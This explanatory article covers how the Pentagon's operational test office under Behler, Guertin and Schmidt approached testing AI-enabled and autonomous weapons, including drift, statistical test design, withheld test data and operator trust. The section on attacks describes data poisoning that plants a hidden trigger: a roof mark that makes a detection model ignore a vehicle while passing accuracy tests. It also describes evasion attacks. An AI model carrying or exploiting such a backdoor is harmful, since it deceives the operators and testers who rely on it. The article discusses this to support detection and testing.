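# Behler, Guertin and Schmidt on testing military AI and autonomous systems

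## The testing office and the priorities of its three directors

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the independent chief weapons tester of the United States Department of Defense. The abbreviation DOT&E refers to both the director and the office, which finds out whether military equipment works when typical troops use it under conditions close to combat. Robert Behler, Nickolas Guertin and Douglas Schmidt led the office in turn between December 2017 and January 2025, with an acting director between their terms.

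Part of the directors' task was to work out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In an AI-enabled system, some function depends on an AI model, often one trained on data. An autonomous system chooses and carries out some actions without a person directing each one. The office had developed around a different sort of weapon. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Douglas Craig Schmidt*, the written questions that a nominee answers before the confirmation hearing, Schmidt wrote that the office's duties and authorities still reflected a "hardware-centric acquisition model". Schmidt thought software, data and algorithms now mattered more.

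### What the law gives the Director

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable when typical military users operate it. A system is effective if a unit can use it to carry out its mission, and suitable if its users can keep it working. The office also judges survivability, which is whether the system can withstand attacks, including cyberattacks.

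Developmental testing comes before operational testing, while engineers are still designing the system, and checks whether the system meets its technical specifications. Section 139 allows the Director only to advise on that work. The military services' operational test agencies run the operational tests. The Director approves their plans, and the office and the agencies then evaluate the data independently, as Guertin explained in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Nickolas Guertin*.

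The office's strongest powers come from a separate provision, section 4171 of the U.S. Code. A major acquisition program cannot begin operational testing until the Director approves in writing the adequacy of the test plan, including its projected funding. After testing, the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is fit for combat. The department cannot make its final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production, the limited output before full-rate production, until the Secretary of Defense and the defense committees of Congress have that report. The committees must receive the same text as the Secretary.

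The production decision has to wait for the Director's report, but section 4171 does not require the report to be favorable, so the Director has no veto under it. The department can also put a system into operational use before the production decision, in which case the Director reports as soon as practicable. The section is stricter about simulation. A major weapon program must complete an initial operational test, and an assessment based only on computer modeling or simulation does not count as one. All three directors wanted more simulation, but for such programs the law let them use it only to supplement field testing, not replace it.

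The office's independence comes mainly from section 139. The Director may report views directly to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, and neither the Director nor the staff answers to the officials who buy weapons. The President can remove a Director but must tell Congress why. Since 2018 the Director has also been entitled to prompt access to data about the simulations that the services propose to use, including the data behind their accreditation. Accreditation is the official acceptance of a simulation for a stated use after checks against live results. Congress amended the section again in 2025, after all three directors had left. The current text, in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, adds a duty to align operational testing with the objectives of the acquisition system and requires the Secretary to request enough money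 for the office to do its work.

### Meeting a specification and doing a mission

Guertin's written answers include an example of why the law separates the two sorts of testing. The office concluded that the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armored truck, met its payload requirement as written but could not accommodate the way soldiers would actually use it, which reduced its performance and reliability. The requirement covered weight but not the space inside the vehicle or the amount of equipment and supplies a crew needs on a long mission, so crews had to stow things in places that got in the way of the mission.

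Someone had written down an easily measured quantity that turned out to be a poor proxy for what the unit needed, though nobody had cheated or miscalculated. An AI model can likewise score well for accuracy on its test data and still be of little use to the operator.

Every nominee for director is asked how far they would hold a system to its formal requirements. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Robert Behler*, Behler agreed to do so, provided the evaluation took place in operationally realistic conditions. Guertin wanted to judge systems against both their requirements and the mission. Schmidt went further and said he would test against current and emerging threats even where the requirements did not mention them. He also wanted operational testers to help write the requirements, so that they would be measurable and relevant to the mission.

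### Who held the office, and when

The dates below come from DOT&E's *Directors, Past & Present*, and the official biographies of the three directors give the same starting days.

| Head of the office | Status | In office |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Behler | Director | 11 December 2017 – 20 January 2021 |
| Raymond O'Toole | Acting | 20 January 2021 – 20 December 2021 |
| Nickolas Guertin | Director | 20 December 2021 – 19 December 2023 |
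| Raymond O'Toole | Acting | 20 December 2023 – 7 April 2024 |
| Douglas Schmidt | Director | 8 April 2024 – 9 January 2025 |

Behler served as director for a little over three years, Guertin for two, and Schmidt for nine months. In April 2021, during a first spell as acting director, O'Toole testified that the office had too few civilian staff overseeing programs and limited expertise in emerging technologies and advanced digital tools. O'Toole also testified that virtually none of the programs the office assessed in fiscal 2020 could survive relevant cyber threats. The committee quoted the staffing testimony when it asked Guertin, and later Schmidt, how they would improve the workforce, so O'Toole's words appear in both nominees' questionnaires.

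Behler spent 31 years in the Air Force and retired as a major general in 2003, according to the Department of Defense's *Robert F. Behler*. He flew more than 65 types of aircraft as an experimental test pilot and flew reconnaissance missions in the SR-71 Blackbird. He also commanded an operational test squadron whose work included the B-1B and B-2 bombers, and in the late 1980s he worked at DOT&E as its assistant for strategic systems. Guertin came from Navy engineering. DOT&E's *The Honorable Nickolas H. Guertin* describes his four decades in submarine operations, shipbuilding, weapons and sensor testing, and acquisition, and his long interest in modular systems whose parts the services can replace separately. Schmidt was a computer scientist from Vanderbilt University.

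Behler, Guertin and Schmidt, who led the office in succession, had all recently worked on software at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. Behler was its chief operating officer and deputy director when President Trump nominated him. Guertin did applied research there on software-reliant systems and said the institute taught him a good deal about automated testing and the integration of AI. Schmidt was its chief technology officer from 2010 to 2012, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Dr. Douglas C. Schmidt*, and later a visiting scientist.

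### What each promised as a nominee

What follows are intentions, given to senators who were deciding whether to confirm the man in front of them.

At Behler's nomination hearing on 7 November 2017, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nominations* (2017), the chairman, John McCain, complained that the department rushed some systems, including the F-35 fighter, through testing too early and delayed others that the forces needed. He expected Behler to strike a balance between the two. Senator Jack Reed spoke of the difficulty of testing new kinds of systems, giving space, cyberspace and lasers as examples.

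Behler, in *Opening Statement Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, called faster acquisition critical and said operational testing could support timely decisions. According to the written answers, testing a system early under realistic conditions reveals faults while they are still cheap to fix, so the services can field working equipment sooner and in increments. Behler proposed to make rapid deployment one of his priorities and to match the amount of operational testing in rapid programs to the mission risk. He also wanted wider use of credible models and simulations to supplement the testing of complex, software-heavy systems.

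The plan relied on integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers plan together so that each can use the other's data. Behler did not think this endangered the office's independent judgment. A more practical difficulty was that the Director does not control the officials responsible for the early tests. The department was then reorganizing its acquisition offices, and Behler said it was unclear who would have authority over developmental testing afterward. He asked the committee to protect its money and staff.

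Four years later, Guertin emphasized continual testing more than early testing. He wanted software and cyber testing repeated throughout a system's life, not only at formal operational test events. Each round would add to the evidence available to evaluators, and simulation and other digital tools would make the repetition affordable. He also named autonomy and AI-enabled equipment among the technologies that the next Director would struggle to test.

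Guertin was warier of speed than Behler had been. He wrote that a shorter acquisition process was necessary but should not lead to surprises in combat, and that he would not hesitate to bring rapid-prototyping and rapid-fielding programs under the office's oversight. He also wanted to address the standing conflict between a program's resources and the adequacy of its tests. This conflict arises partly because section 4171 makes each major program pay for its required operational test out of its own funds, which gives a program manager who is short of money a reason to want a smaller test.

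Schmidt listed three priorities. One was multi-domain testing, which reproduces a battlefield where forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace depend on one another, often while an enemy jams or attacks the links between them. Schmidt also wanted to put the department's data strategy into practice across the testing community, so that analysts could use digital tools for planning, analysis and reporting. Finally, he promised Congress regular, detailed accounts of test results and standing meetings for members and their staff.

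By then the committee was asking about AI at length, including how testers should deal with hallucinations and data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data a model depends on. Schmidt's general priorities already included AI, both as a subject of testing and as a testing tool.

The committee asked Guertin and Schmidt how they would measure progress on their priorities. Guertin gave no measure, while Schmidt offered two and said he would develop others. Schmidt would judge multi-domain testing by the development and integration of advanced physical and virtual test capabilities. He would judge the work on data, technology and training by how much it shortened the cycle from concept to field testing, which he hoped to cut by an unspecified "significant percentage". For the first six months of a tenure that lasted only nine, he planned mainly to build partnerships with other parts of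 the department and with Congress.

These documents also call for caution because Guertin and Schmidt gave the same answer, word for word, about making data visible, accessible, traceable, secure and integrated, and their answers on digital transformation share whole sentences. Both probably drew on text that the office or the department supplied. Where the two questionnaires agree this closely, they are better evidence of the institution's position than of either man's thinking. Passages where a nominee departs from his predecessor, such as Schmidt's on requirements, are more informative about the nominee.

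### The five aims and what Schmidt kept

Guertin did not begin with a blank page. In January 2021, the month Behler left, the office released a science and technology plan with five focus areas for the next five years, and DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2021 put software and cybersecurity testing at the head of them. As a nominee Guertin had said that carrying out this plan would help the department understand what it was fielding. Once in office he replaced it with a broader strategy, which he signed in June 2022, as he wrote in the introduction to DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2022. Slides that DOT&E presented in 2023 give its five aims:

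- test the way we fight;
- accelerate the delivery of weapons that work;
- improve the survivability of the department in contested environments;
- pioneer the testing of weapon systems built to change over time;
- foster an agile and enduring testing workforce.

The summary in DOT&E's fiscal 2022 report lists AI and machine learning among the pressures behind the strategy, along with software-reliant systems, data management, the demand for speed and the difficulty of finding talent. In its April 2023 plan for implementing the strategy, DOT&E (2023) called for continuous evaluation of AI's operational and ethical performance.

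Schmidt kept all five aims. He had already referred to the strategy's "pillars" in his answers to the Senate, and his keynote slides from November 2024 still use them. The slides were published by SERC (2024), a university-based systems engineering research center. Most of what he had promised fits within the five aims. Multi-domain testing falls under the aim of testing the way the forces fight, and his concern with jamming and cyberattack falls under survivability. Openness with Congress does not fit under any of them.

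The fourth aim matters most for AI. By the fiscal 2024 annual report, DOT&E's *Strategy Implementation Plan* included three intended results for it: wider use of credible digital tools, adequate assessment of how AI-enabled systems perform operationally and ethically, and the means to keep testing and monitoring programs after the services start using them.

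## Testing systems that change after they are fielded

Guertin set five aims, and Schmidt kept them. The one about weapons built to change over time conflicts most directly with the office's traditional routine, because the findings of an operational test apply only to the version that the troops used. Guertin's staff concluded in DOT&E's *Proven Warfighting Capabilities Delivered at the Speed of Need* (2023) that one large test before the production decision does not suit software that developers keep upgrading.

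Such findings can go out of date in several ways. Guertin told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the department now adds capability more often by upgrading an existing platform than by fielding a new one, and that adversaries improve their cyberattack tools as often as every few weeks. An AI model's performance can also decline even if nobody changes the model, because conditions in the field may differ from those in its training data. If the model keeps learning in service, its behavior can change without a new release. Testers use the term "drift" for a change in a fielded model's performance.

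Even wear in a lens may change how well a fielded system performs. Freeman and Kerr (2024), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*, report on research that Virginia Tech led for the office. One team simulated an optical sensor with a lens, a camera and an object-detection algorithm. The team damaged pixels, dimmed the image, and doubled or halved the resolution, and found that changes in the physical parts altered the algorithm's performance. The team had not yet calibrated the simulation against a real sensor, so the experiment shows that hardware changes can affect detection but not by how much.

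### Evidence gathered through service life

In 2017 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Behler whether each new increment of a system should have its own follow-on operational test. He said yes, because "T&E is never done", especially for software-heavy systems, where most changes that affect performance come through software. Here too he would have matched the amount of testing to the risk rather than run a full-scale test every time.

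Behler also wanted testers to start before a program formally existed. They would help assess the capability gap the program was meant to fill and check that its requirements were testable. Early results could then shape the request for proposals and the contract. For software built in short cycles, he wanted developmental and operational testers to work as one team inside the program.

Behler still held this view in office. At Edwards Air Force Base in June 2019 he said, "I want testers to be involved with the program at the very beginning", according to Casem (2019), in *DoD Test and Evaluation Director offers insight into future of testing*. He hoped that earlier testing would bring back the pace at which the United States had produced the Century-series fighters of the 1950s and 1960s, such as the F-100 Super Sabre.

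There is little record of what Behler said about AI while in office. Casem mentions that he described the future of testing in a world of cyberwarfare and AI, but does not give his argument. In DOT&E's *FY 2018 Annual Report* (2018), Behler wrote that emergent technologies "will challenge T&E in new ways". Inside Defense summarized his concern as a lack of adequate tools, ranges and skills for testing many new technologies, including autonomous systems. ExecutiveGov quoted a passage from one of the office's annual reports about automation and AI beginning to transform the cyber domain, but that passage concerns threats to networks more than how to test an AI-enabled weapon.

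Behler made his most specific remark on autonomy before he took office. In 2017 he told the committee that it would be hard to evaluate groups of crewed and autonomous systems fighting as one force, particularly when the department kept recombining old and new systems built to different cybersecurity standards. He evidently saw autonomy as a testing problem that the department was poorly equipped to handle. How he would have tested a learning system can only be inferred from his views on software in general.

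Guertin described in more detail how continual testing would work. Department policy already required programs on its software pathway to build in ways to collect data while the system is in use. Testers could add these data to the results of many small tests, and evaluators could give a judgment whenever someone needed one. Follow-on testing would no longer be a "big bang" event. Guertin also wanted built-in diagnostics that warn when software behaves incorrectly, and continuous monitoring on a par with that of commercial systems.

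His staff took the idea further in the 2023 slides. They asked where the testing of AI begins and ends, and added, "Or should it end at all?" They suggested that some form of testing during operations might become normal, and that testers might need AI tools to do it at that scale.

Schmidt gave the Senate Armed Services Committee almost the same text as Guertin on instrumented software, but left out the remark about the "big bang". He added that AI-enabled systems will need operational testing throughout their service life to catch drift in performance and changes in survivability. The plan for sustaining a model should cover monitoring, periodic recalibration and reassessment, and eventually the model's retirement and possible replacement. He also complained that test reporting had hardly changed in 50 years. Evaluators would have to report as fast as developers released software, because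 a finding about drift is much less useful if it arrives after the next version.

Continual testing also has weaknesses. Data from ordinary use cover only the situations users happened to meet, so rare dangerous ones may be missing. Often nobody knows afterward whether the system was right, for instance whether an object it ignored was harmless. The Director's legal position is also weaker, because full-rate production has to wait for the Director's report but a routine software update does not. Guertin's staff acknowledged that existing laws, policies and organizations made continual testing hard to carry out.

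### More conditions than live testing can cover

Live tests cannot cover every situation an autonomous system may meet. Suppose a ground vehicle's behavior depends on eight conditions, such as light, weather, terrain and jamming, and each has four settings. There are then 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations, and testers doing ten runs a day would need about 18 years to try each one once.

Testers therefore use statistical design to choose a sample of runs. One method uses a covering array, a list of runs chosen so that every pair of settings from different conditions occurs at least once. The illustration contains 448 such pairs and each run covers 28 of them, so fewer than 50 well-chosen runs can include them all. Freeman and Kerr explain that the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of conditions. However, two settings may often appear together, which makes it hard to tell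 which of them caused a failure. A covering array built on pairs can also miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as dusk, dust and jamming.

It helps testers to know which conditions affect a model's performance. The Virginia Tech researchers took a public set of overhead images of aircraft and trained 31 object-detection models, leaving one setting of one condition out of each model's training data. They then compared performance on images with and without the missing setting. Leaving out an image resolution, a type of landscape or an hour of the day made a significant difference on all three accuracy measures. Leaving out a season made a significant difference on only one, recall, which is the share of real objects that a model finds. Leaving out a random label, included as a control, made no significant difference. Such results help define a model's operating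 envelope, the range of conditions in which testers know how well it performs. The method becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows, because it needs a separate model for every omission.

Testers can also adapt the test design as they go. The researchers recommended this for electronic-warfare systems that use AI, because runs at a test facility are very expensive and typically limited to a couple of thousand over a few weeks. Testers would start with a sparse set of conditions and add runs where the system's responses show the most error or variation.

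Guertin's main answer to the problem was a virtual range, a simulated environment where testers can put an autonomous system through far more situations than live events allow. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that confidence in such a system depends on knowing how it responds to combinations of circumstances. Testing these in live events alone, he said, would cost too much and take too long, and only a virtual range could supply enough data about the system's decisions.

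Guertin wanted the range to look for more than collisions, because a machine can also fail by being too careful. A test that counted only accidents would give its best score to a vehicle that never moved, but, as he said, "a system that over-maneuvers can never get to its objective". A vehicle has to decide when a shape ahead is enough of a hazard to justify a detour. If its threshold is low, it swerves around every bush and may never arrive. Raising the threshold gets it there sooner but increases the risk that it hits something. Guertin wanted developers to find the right threshold for each intended mission, since it could differ greatly between missions. For example, a supply run in peacetime and a dash under fire would justify different risks.

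### Checking the simulation against live data

A virtual range can produce thousands of runs cheaply, but the results may not match real-world performance. All three nominees said that evaluators should check a simulation against live results before relying on it, but they disagreed about how much it could reduce the need for live testing.

Behler was the most conservative. He wanted operational testers to use the real product wherever possible, and to use simulation to help choose which conditions to test live and to add confidence where live testing was limited. An independent test agency would have to accredit the simulation. He was willing to see simulation used more aggressively in developmental testing.

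Guertin thought the balance between live testing and simulation should change as a system and its models mature. For a new technology, he wrote, testers might need more live data to validate the simulation than to assess the system directly. The virtual range is therefore a poor way to save money on an unfamiliar machine until its later versions. For those, he thought, "significantly less live testing is appropriate", provided the simulation is credible. He still insisted on some live events, particularly under the most stressing conditions, to give operators confidence and expose the simulation's errors.

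Schmidt repeated Guertin's view that testers could rely more on virtual testing as validation raised their confidence. But he also wrote in his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee that progress in simulation "will not reduce the need for actual testing". He wanted evaluators to quantify the uncertainty in a simulation's results before using them in place of a test, and noted that reducing this uncertainty may require more live testing. His model was the Department of Energy, which developed such methods to maintain confidence in nuclear weapons after the United States stopped explosive testing in the 1990s. The comparison shows how large an effort he had in mind, but it is less reassuring for a new autonomous vehicle, which lacks the decades of live test data that existed for nuclear weapons.

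Guertin's expected savings depend on his assumption that much of the data from earlier versions "remains pertinent" to later ones. This is plausible for a missile with a new radio, but much less certain for a vehicle whose developers have retrained its steering model, because retraining can change the vehicle's behavior in situations unrelated to the reason for the update.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

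Suppose the illustrative vehicle's testers want to show, with 95% confidence, that it completes at least 95% of its runs. A vehicle that is only 95% reliable has a probability of 0.95ⁿ of completing n runs in a row, which falls below 5% at the 59th run. The testers therefore need 59 runs without a failure, which take about six days. If one run fails, they need 93 runs in total.

The result is an average over the mix of conditions in the test and holds only for that mix. A vehicle that always fails in some rare combination of conditions could easily complete all 59 runs without encountering it. The result also applies only to the version tested. After an update, the testers could rely on the old runs alone, which assumes that the update changed nothing important. They could instead discard the old runs and do another 59, but that would be hard to sustain with monthly updates.

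Freeman and Kerr propose a middle course based on Bayesian statistics. Evaluators begin with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what they already know about something such as a system's reliability. They update it with new test data to get the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next round. Contractor, developmental and operational tests can all contribute to the same estimate. When the system or its environment changes, the evaluators give the earlier evidence less weight, which increases the uncertainty until new data reduce it.

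In a simplified calculation, if the testers count each of the vehicle's 59 old runs as half a run, they need 29 new runs without a failure to get back to the same confidence. If they count each as a quarter, they need 44.

The difficulty is choosing the weight. The researchers compared several Bayesian ways of combining developmental and operational data on the reliability of the Stryker, a family of armored vehicles. They found that pooling the data helped, but that evaluators needed careful, justifiable assumptions to defend the results. Evaluators need the same care after an update, when they must judge how different the new version is before they have much data on it. A program manager paying for the test has a reason to argue that the update was minor.

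The Virginia Tech team also reviewed what happens to machine-learning systems after deployment. It recommended monitoring them live to catch unexpected failures and improving regression testing, in which testers repeat earlier tests after a change to check whether it broke anything. Engineers often shrink a model or convert it to another format so that it fits on equipment in the field. This can make the model slower or use more computing resources without making it fail outright, and traditional tests have trouble detecting such faults. Monitoring and regression tests would give evaluators evidence for choosing a weight, so they wouldn't have to guess one from the developers' description of the update.

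### Whether early testers can stay independent

All of this brings testers close to the people whose work they judge. A tester who has spent two years inside a program may have suggested part of the design and may share the team's worry about its deadline. The objection is that this tester can no longer judge the system independently.

Behler told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2017 that combined test planning and execution did not limit the office's independent evaluation. He thought testers and program officials shared the goal of fielding good equipment quickly. He accepted that the independence of the services' test agencies would "always be a concern" and wanted a clear separation between them and the officials who buy weapons. Guertin had no such concern and pointed to the office's separate evaluation of the data.

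The reply is convincing for shared data, since two organizations can use the same test runs and reach different conclusions. It is less convincing when testers take part in the program's work. Behler wanted testers embedded in software programs as active members of the acquisition team, but he also endorsed the legal rule against hiring outside advisers who had helped to develop, produce or test the system under evaluation. That rule is based on the idea that taking part can compromise a person's judgment, which may also apply to government employees.

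As of May 2023, the office had "not yet" fully defined how government testers could work with software teams and keep their independence, according to slides by Guertin's staff. Bayesian methods make this question more pressing, because whoever decides how much weight to give old evidence also decides how much new testing a program must do. Embedded testers will know best what an update changed, but if they also choose the weight, the Director's separate evaluation will start from a judgment made inside the program.

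## Evaluating an AI system's data, behaviour and users

Testers can in principle read the rules that engineers write for ordinary software. But an AI model derives its rules from patterns in its training data, so nobody can tell what it will do at dusk or in snow just by inspecting it. Operational testers therefore have to examine things they once left to developers, most importantly the data.

In January 2024, Schmidt described how he would do this in written answers to the Senate. That December, as Director, he approved the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal its own weapons are. Comparing the manual with his answers shows which of his promises became requirements.

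### How the manual came about

The work began under Guertin, whose office led a workshop on AI in August 2023 and released a report alongside it. According to *Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems* (DiNardo, 2024), the report concluded that no test range was ready for realistic tests of fully autonomous or AI systems. It called for range capabilities that none of the national ranges had, and the office moved toward portable test kits. A kit can carry instruments to an existing range, but it probably could not supply a realistic enemy or a few blocks of city streets.

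Safety rules can also slow range testing. In March 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended broader test safety policies that take account of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because no crew is at risk when an uncrewed vehicle crashes (CNAS 2025). That is a good reason to relax rules written to protect pilots and drivers, but a weaker one where the vehicle is armed or people are working nearby.

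By October 2023 Guertin's staff were designing a single risk-based framework for testing AI across the acquisition system. Slides from DOT&E list four pilot cases: attacks on AI, a light robotic combat vehicle, simulation for unmanned underwater vehicles, and electronic warfare systems that use AI. The staff hoped the framework would also expose duplicated work and gaps across the department.

Schmidt acknowledged as a nominee that the office had already begun a "major effort" on new testing policy, including policy for AI, so the manual was not his work alone. His November 2024 keynote, *Operational Test & Evaluation Considerations for Emerging Technologies*, listed the manual among six policy documents due "soon". The slides list AI, cyber, software and simulation as the main challenge areas for testing, and depict a battlefield with large numbers of expendable systems that rely on autonomy.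 Most of the material on AI concerns generative AI as an aid to testers, with much less on how to test an AI-enabled weapon.

The manual took effect on 9 December 2024, a month before Schmidt left office. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, because the office considered the test procedures for this method the most mature. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore does not cover weapon systems built around language models, though Schmidt was recommending such models to testers.

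### Training data and the pipeline

Schmidt told the Senate Armed Services Committee that testers must know the breadth and quantity of the data used to train a system. Suppose a model searches drone images for missile launchers. Testers who know that most of its training images show deserts in daylight can expect trouble in forests and at night, and test it more in those conditions. Examining the data exposes likely blind spots and biases before range testing and helps testers decide how much operational testing the system needs.

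He also wanted testers to check whether the data reach the model on time and undamaged, whether testers can find the data, and whether different subsystems represent them consistently. If one sensor reports distance in feet and another in meters, the model can receive inconsistent distances even though both sensors work perfectly.

Schmidt's most distinctive proposal was to evaluate the training pipeline, meaning the data, tools and steps that produce the model, "as though it is part of the actual system itself". If the people who label the launcher images regularly mistook a certain decoy for a real launcher, a test of the finished model would show the resulting errors but not their cause. Developers might patch the current model, but the error would return the next time they retrained it.

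Schmidt would also have tested how quickly developers could retrain a system on new data from the field. An enemy that repaints its launchers every month will defeat a model that takes three months to retrain. A useful measurement would run from the first report of a problem until the unit has a corrected model, and would include retesting so that a program couldn't improve its score by skipping it. Schmidt did not say when the measurement should start or end, and the manual does not require anyone to time retraining.

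The Department of Defense manual is much more exact about data. It distinguishes four datasets:

| Dataset | Use | Available to developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | To teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | To check its learning and tune the settings that control it | Yes |
| Test | To assess the trained model's capabilities and limits | Yes, shared with testers |
| Independent test | To assess operational performance on unseen data | No |

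The independent set must not share any item with the other three. It must contain some data like the training data and some from outside its range. Testers keep the set from the developers because developers who could see it would tune the model to it, even without meaning to. If the launcher model finds 95% of launchers in the shared test images and 60% in the withheld ones, it may have learned peculiarities of the images its developers had, or it may be failing in the new conditions. Evaluators would have to score the familiar and unfamiliar parts of the withheld set separately to tell which.

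This arrangement has weak points. In one passage developers and testers share the "test datasets", while in another the testers must withhold "the test datasets" for independent evaluation. The second passage presumably means the independent set, but a contractor could argue otherwise. The program manager also helps to establish the "trusted agent" who supports the development and upkeep of the test data, which gives the program some influence over its own testing. A withheld set also becomes a less reliable test with use, since developers learn something each time testers tell them which cases the model failed. The manual provides for the set to grow over time, which should slow this.

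### Measures that fit the mission

Schmidt wanted performance measures that were meaningful in operations. Test strategies under the manual must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how testers will derive others from the mission. Accuracy is the share of all the model's judgments that are correct, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real.

Accuracy, precision and recall can differ widely. For example, a model might search 10,000 drone images, 100 of which contain a launcher, and find 90 of the launchers but also raise 900 false alarms. Its recall (the share of launchers found) is 90% and its accuracy is about 91%, but its precision (the share of alarms that are real) is only 9%. A model that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate on the same images but would find no launchers.

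Good precision and recall do not show that a unit can do its mission. The model may miss the launchers that matter most, or find launchers only after they have fired. CNAS noted that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance and recommended that testers revise their metrics as they learn more, as AI companies do. This is sound advice, but a program could push for whichever measure makes its system look best. Evaluators could guard against that by reporting the old measure alongside the new one.

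The manual also follows Schmidt in focusing mainly on testing the whole system. An evaluation "may include" separate testing of the model, but it must test the model together with the rest of the system. This matters because errors accumulate across models that might each pass a separate test. For example, one model might detect an object, a second identify it and a third predict its movement. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time.

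Developers can train a model several times on the same data and get different models, because training involves chance. The manual requires evaluators to consider this variation. A good result for one trained model is limited evidence about another, even if the data is the same.

### Whether users trust the system appropriately

Schmidt wanted tests with representative users and continued monitoring of their trust after fielding. In the launcher example, an operator who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row may dismiss the next alarm even though it is real, while one who has seen the model succeed all week may forward a false alarm without checking it. The same model can lead to both failures, and a test without operators would reveal neither.

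The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and whether they can recognize and react to unexpected behavior. Testers must also consider ease of use, response time, workload and the quality of the instructions. The manual allows them to take cognitive and physiological measurements of operators.

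One item on the list is "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". This is a poor goal by itself, since a persuasive but unreliable system could achieve it. Testers would learn more by measuring how often operators accept a wrong output and how often they reject a correct one. Making operators suspicious of everything would lower the first rate but raise the second.

### Attacks on the data and the model

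Schmidt proposed countering data poisoning and other attacks on AI by examining the database together with the people, processes and technology that protect it. Testers would check whether the defenders could detect an anomaly, limit the damage and restore the data. He pointed out that data can also become unusable because nobody keeps them up to date.

Poisoning needs this wider examination because an accuracy test may miss it. An attacker can add training images that teach the launcher model to ignore any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof. The model will then perform normally on every test image without the mark. Testers are more likely to find the problem if they trace the source of the training data, or if they have a red team (a group that plays the enemy) plant corrupted data to see whether anyone notices.

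The manual requires live-fire testing to include poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction attacks. Evasion means deceiving a finished model, for instance with a paint pattern that makes a launcher look like a truck. Interrogation means querying a system to obtain information from it. Security researchers generally use "extraction" for stealing a model or its training data, but the manual's glossary defines it as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques. That definition describes ordinary data analysis, so a test team that relied on it would not know what attack to attempt.

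Schmidt answered the committee's question about hallucinations by discussing data quality, attacks, trust and changes in behavior, but gave no test for hallucination. The manual requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. However, it excludes generative AI, the technology most associated with them.

### Ethical benchmarks and "autonomy readiness levels"

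Asked how the office would test AI for responsible behavior, Schmidt told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he would support "quantitative ethical benchmarks" and a framework for responsible autonomy. The measures would reflect military values, the department's ethical principles for AI and international humanitarian law. He also wanted to break the five principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) down into "autonomy readiness levels". Simulated scenarios, checked against live data, would show whether a system and its user produced appropriate outcomes in combat conditions.

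Neither proposal was defined well enough to test. Schmidt gave no example of a benchmark and did not say how many readiness levels there would be, what a system would have to do to reach one, or whether it could rate high on one principle and low on another. He said he would work with ethicists, lawyers and military operators on solutions, which suggests that he considered the matter unfinished.

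Some of the principles are easier to turn into tests than others. The manual defines a governable system partly as one that can be disengaged or deactivated when it behaves in an unintended way. Testers can send the stop command under jamming and record how many seconds the system takes to stop. An equitable system is fair and unbiased, which has a reasonably clear meaning for software that selects people for promotion but a less clear one for a model that looks for launchers. Testers could compare error rates between regions or groups of civilians, but somebody would have to choose the groups and make a non-statistical judgment about how large a difference is acceptable.

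The manual's requirements do not mention ethical benchmarks or autonomy readiness levels. Test strategies must "document and demonstrate" alignment with the five principles in the context of the mission, and the manual refers testers to the department's Responsible AI Toolkit for specifics. The manual sets no passing score, so two test agencies could follow it faithfully and reach different conclusions about the same system.

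### Access to what vendors own

Most of these tests require access to material that a company may own. Guertin described a similar problem to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2021. He said that contracts with commercial cloud vendors generally did not let the department independently assess the security of the vendors' infrastructure, so it could not adequately test the cybersecurity of any military capability in a commercial cloud. He wanted every cloud contract to permit such tests and wanted vendors to report breaches immediately.

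By the time Schmidt was nominated, Congress had required independent and realistic cyber assessments of commercial clouds that hold classified data. Schmidt supported the requirement and said that some programs were beginning to give government test teams access. He also said that as the department used more AI, access to proprietary algorithms would be "essential" for adequate operational testing. He rejected relying on vendors' own tests, which lack independence, but was willing to use their data within a wider program.

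Test results alone do not show whether the test images were already in the training data or whether the vendor recently changed the model. To check these things, the training data and version history are more useful than the algorithm. A vendor might object that its model is a trade secret and that the government can judge a product by its results. This is partly right, because testers can learn a great deal by running a system under many conditions, and they can seldom tell how a neural network behaves by reading the millions of numbers inside it.

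The manual's list is therefore wider than Schmidt's. Test organizations are to work with the program manager on contract terms that would give them access to training and validation data, trained models, training methods and the developer's computing environment, in enough detail to check the developer's own results. The program manager must also make sure testers have the training data and the model's technical specifications. A department manual cannot bind a company, so if the program manager signs a contract without these terms, the testers may have to buy access later or do without it.

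### Duties over a program's life

The manual ties its requirements to the stages of a program, not to calendar deadlines. During planning, a program must produce a test strategy with short documents describing each dataset and model, a plan for evaluating people and machine together, and a plan for monitoring the system in service. The team that coordinates testing must include experts in AI or autonomy. Test plans must state when and how often developers retrain a model, including during the test itself, so that evaluators know which version produced which result.

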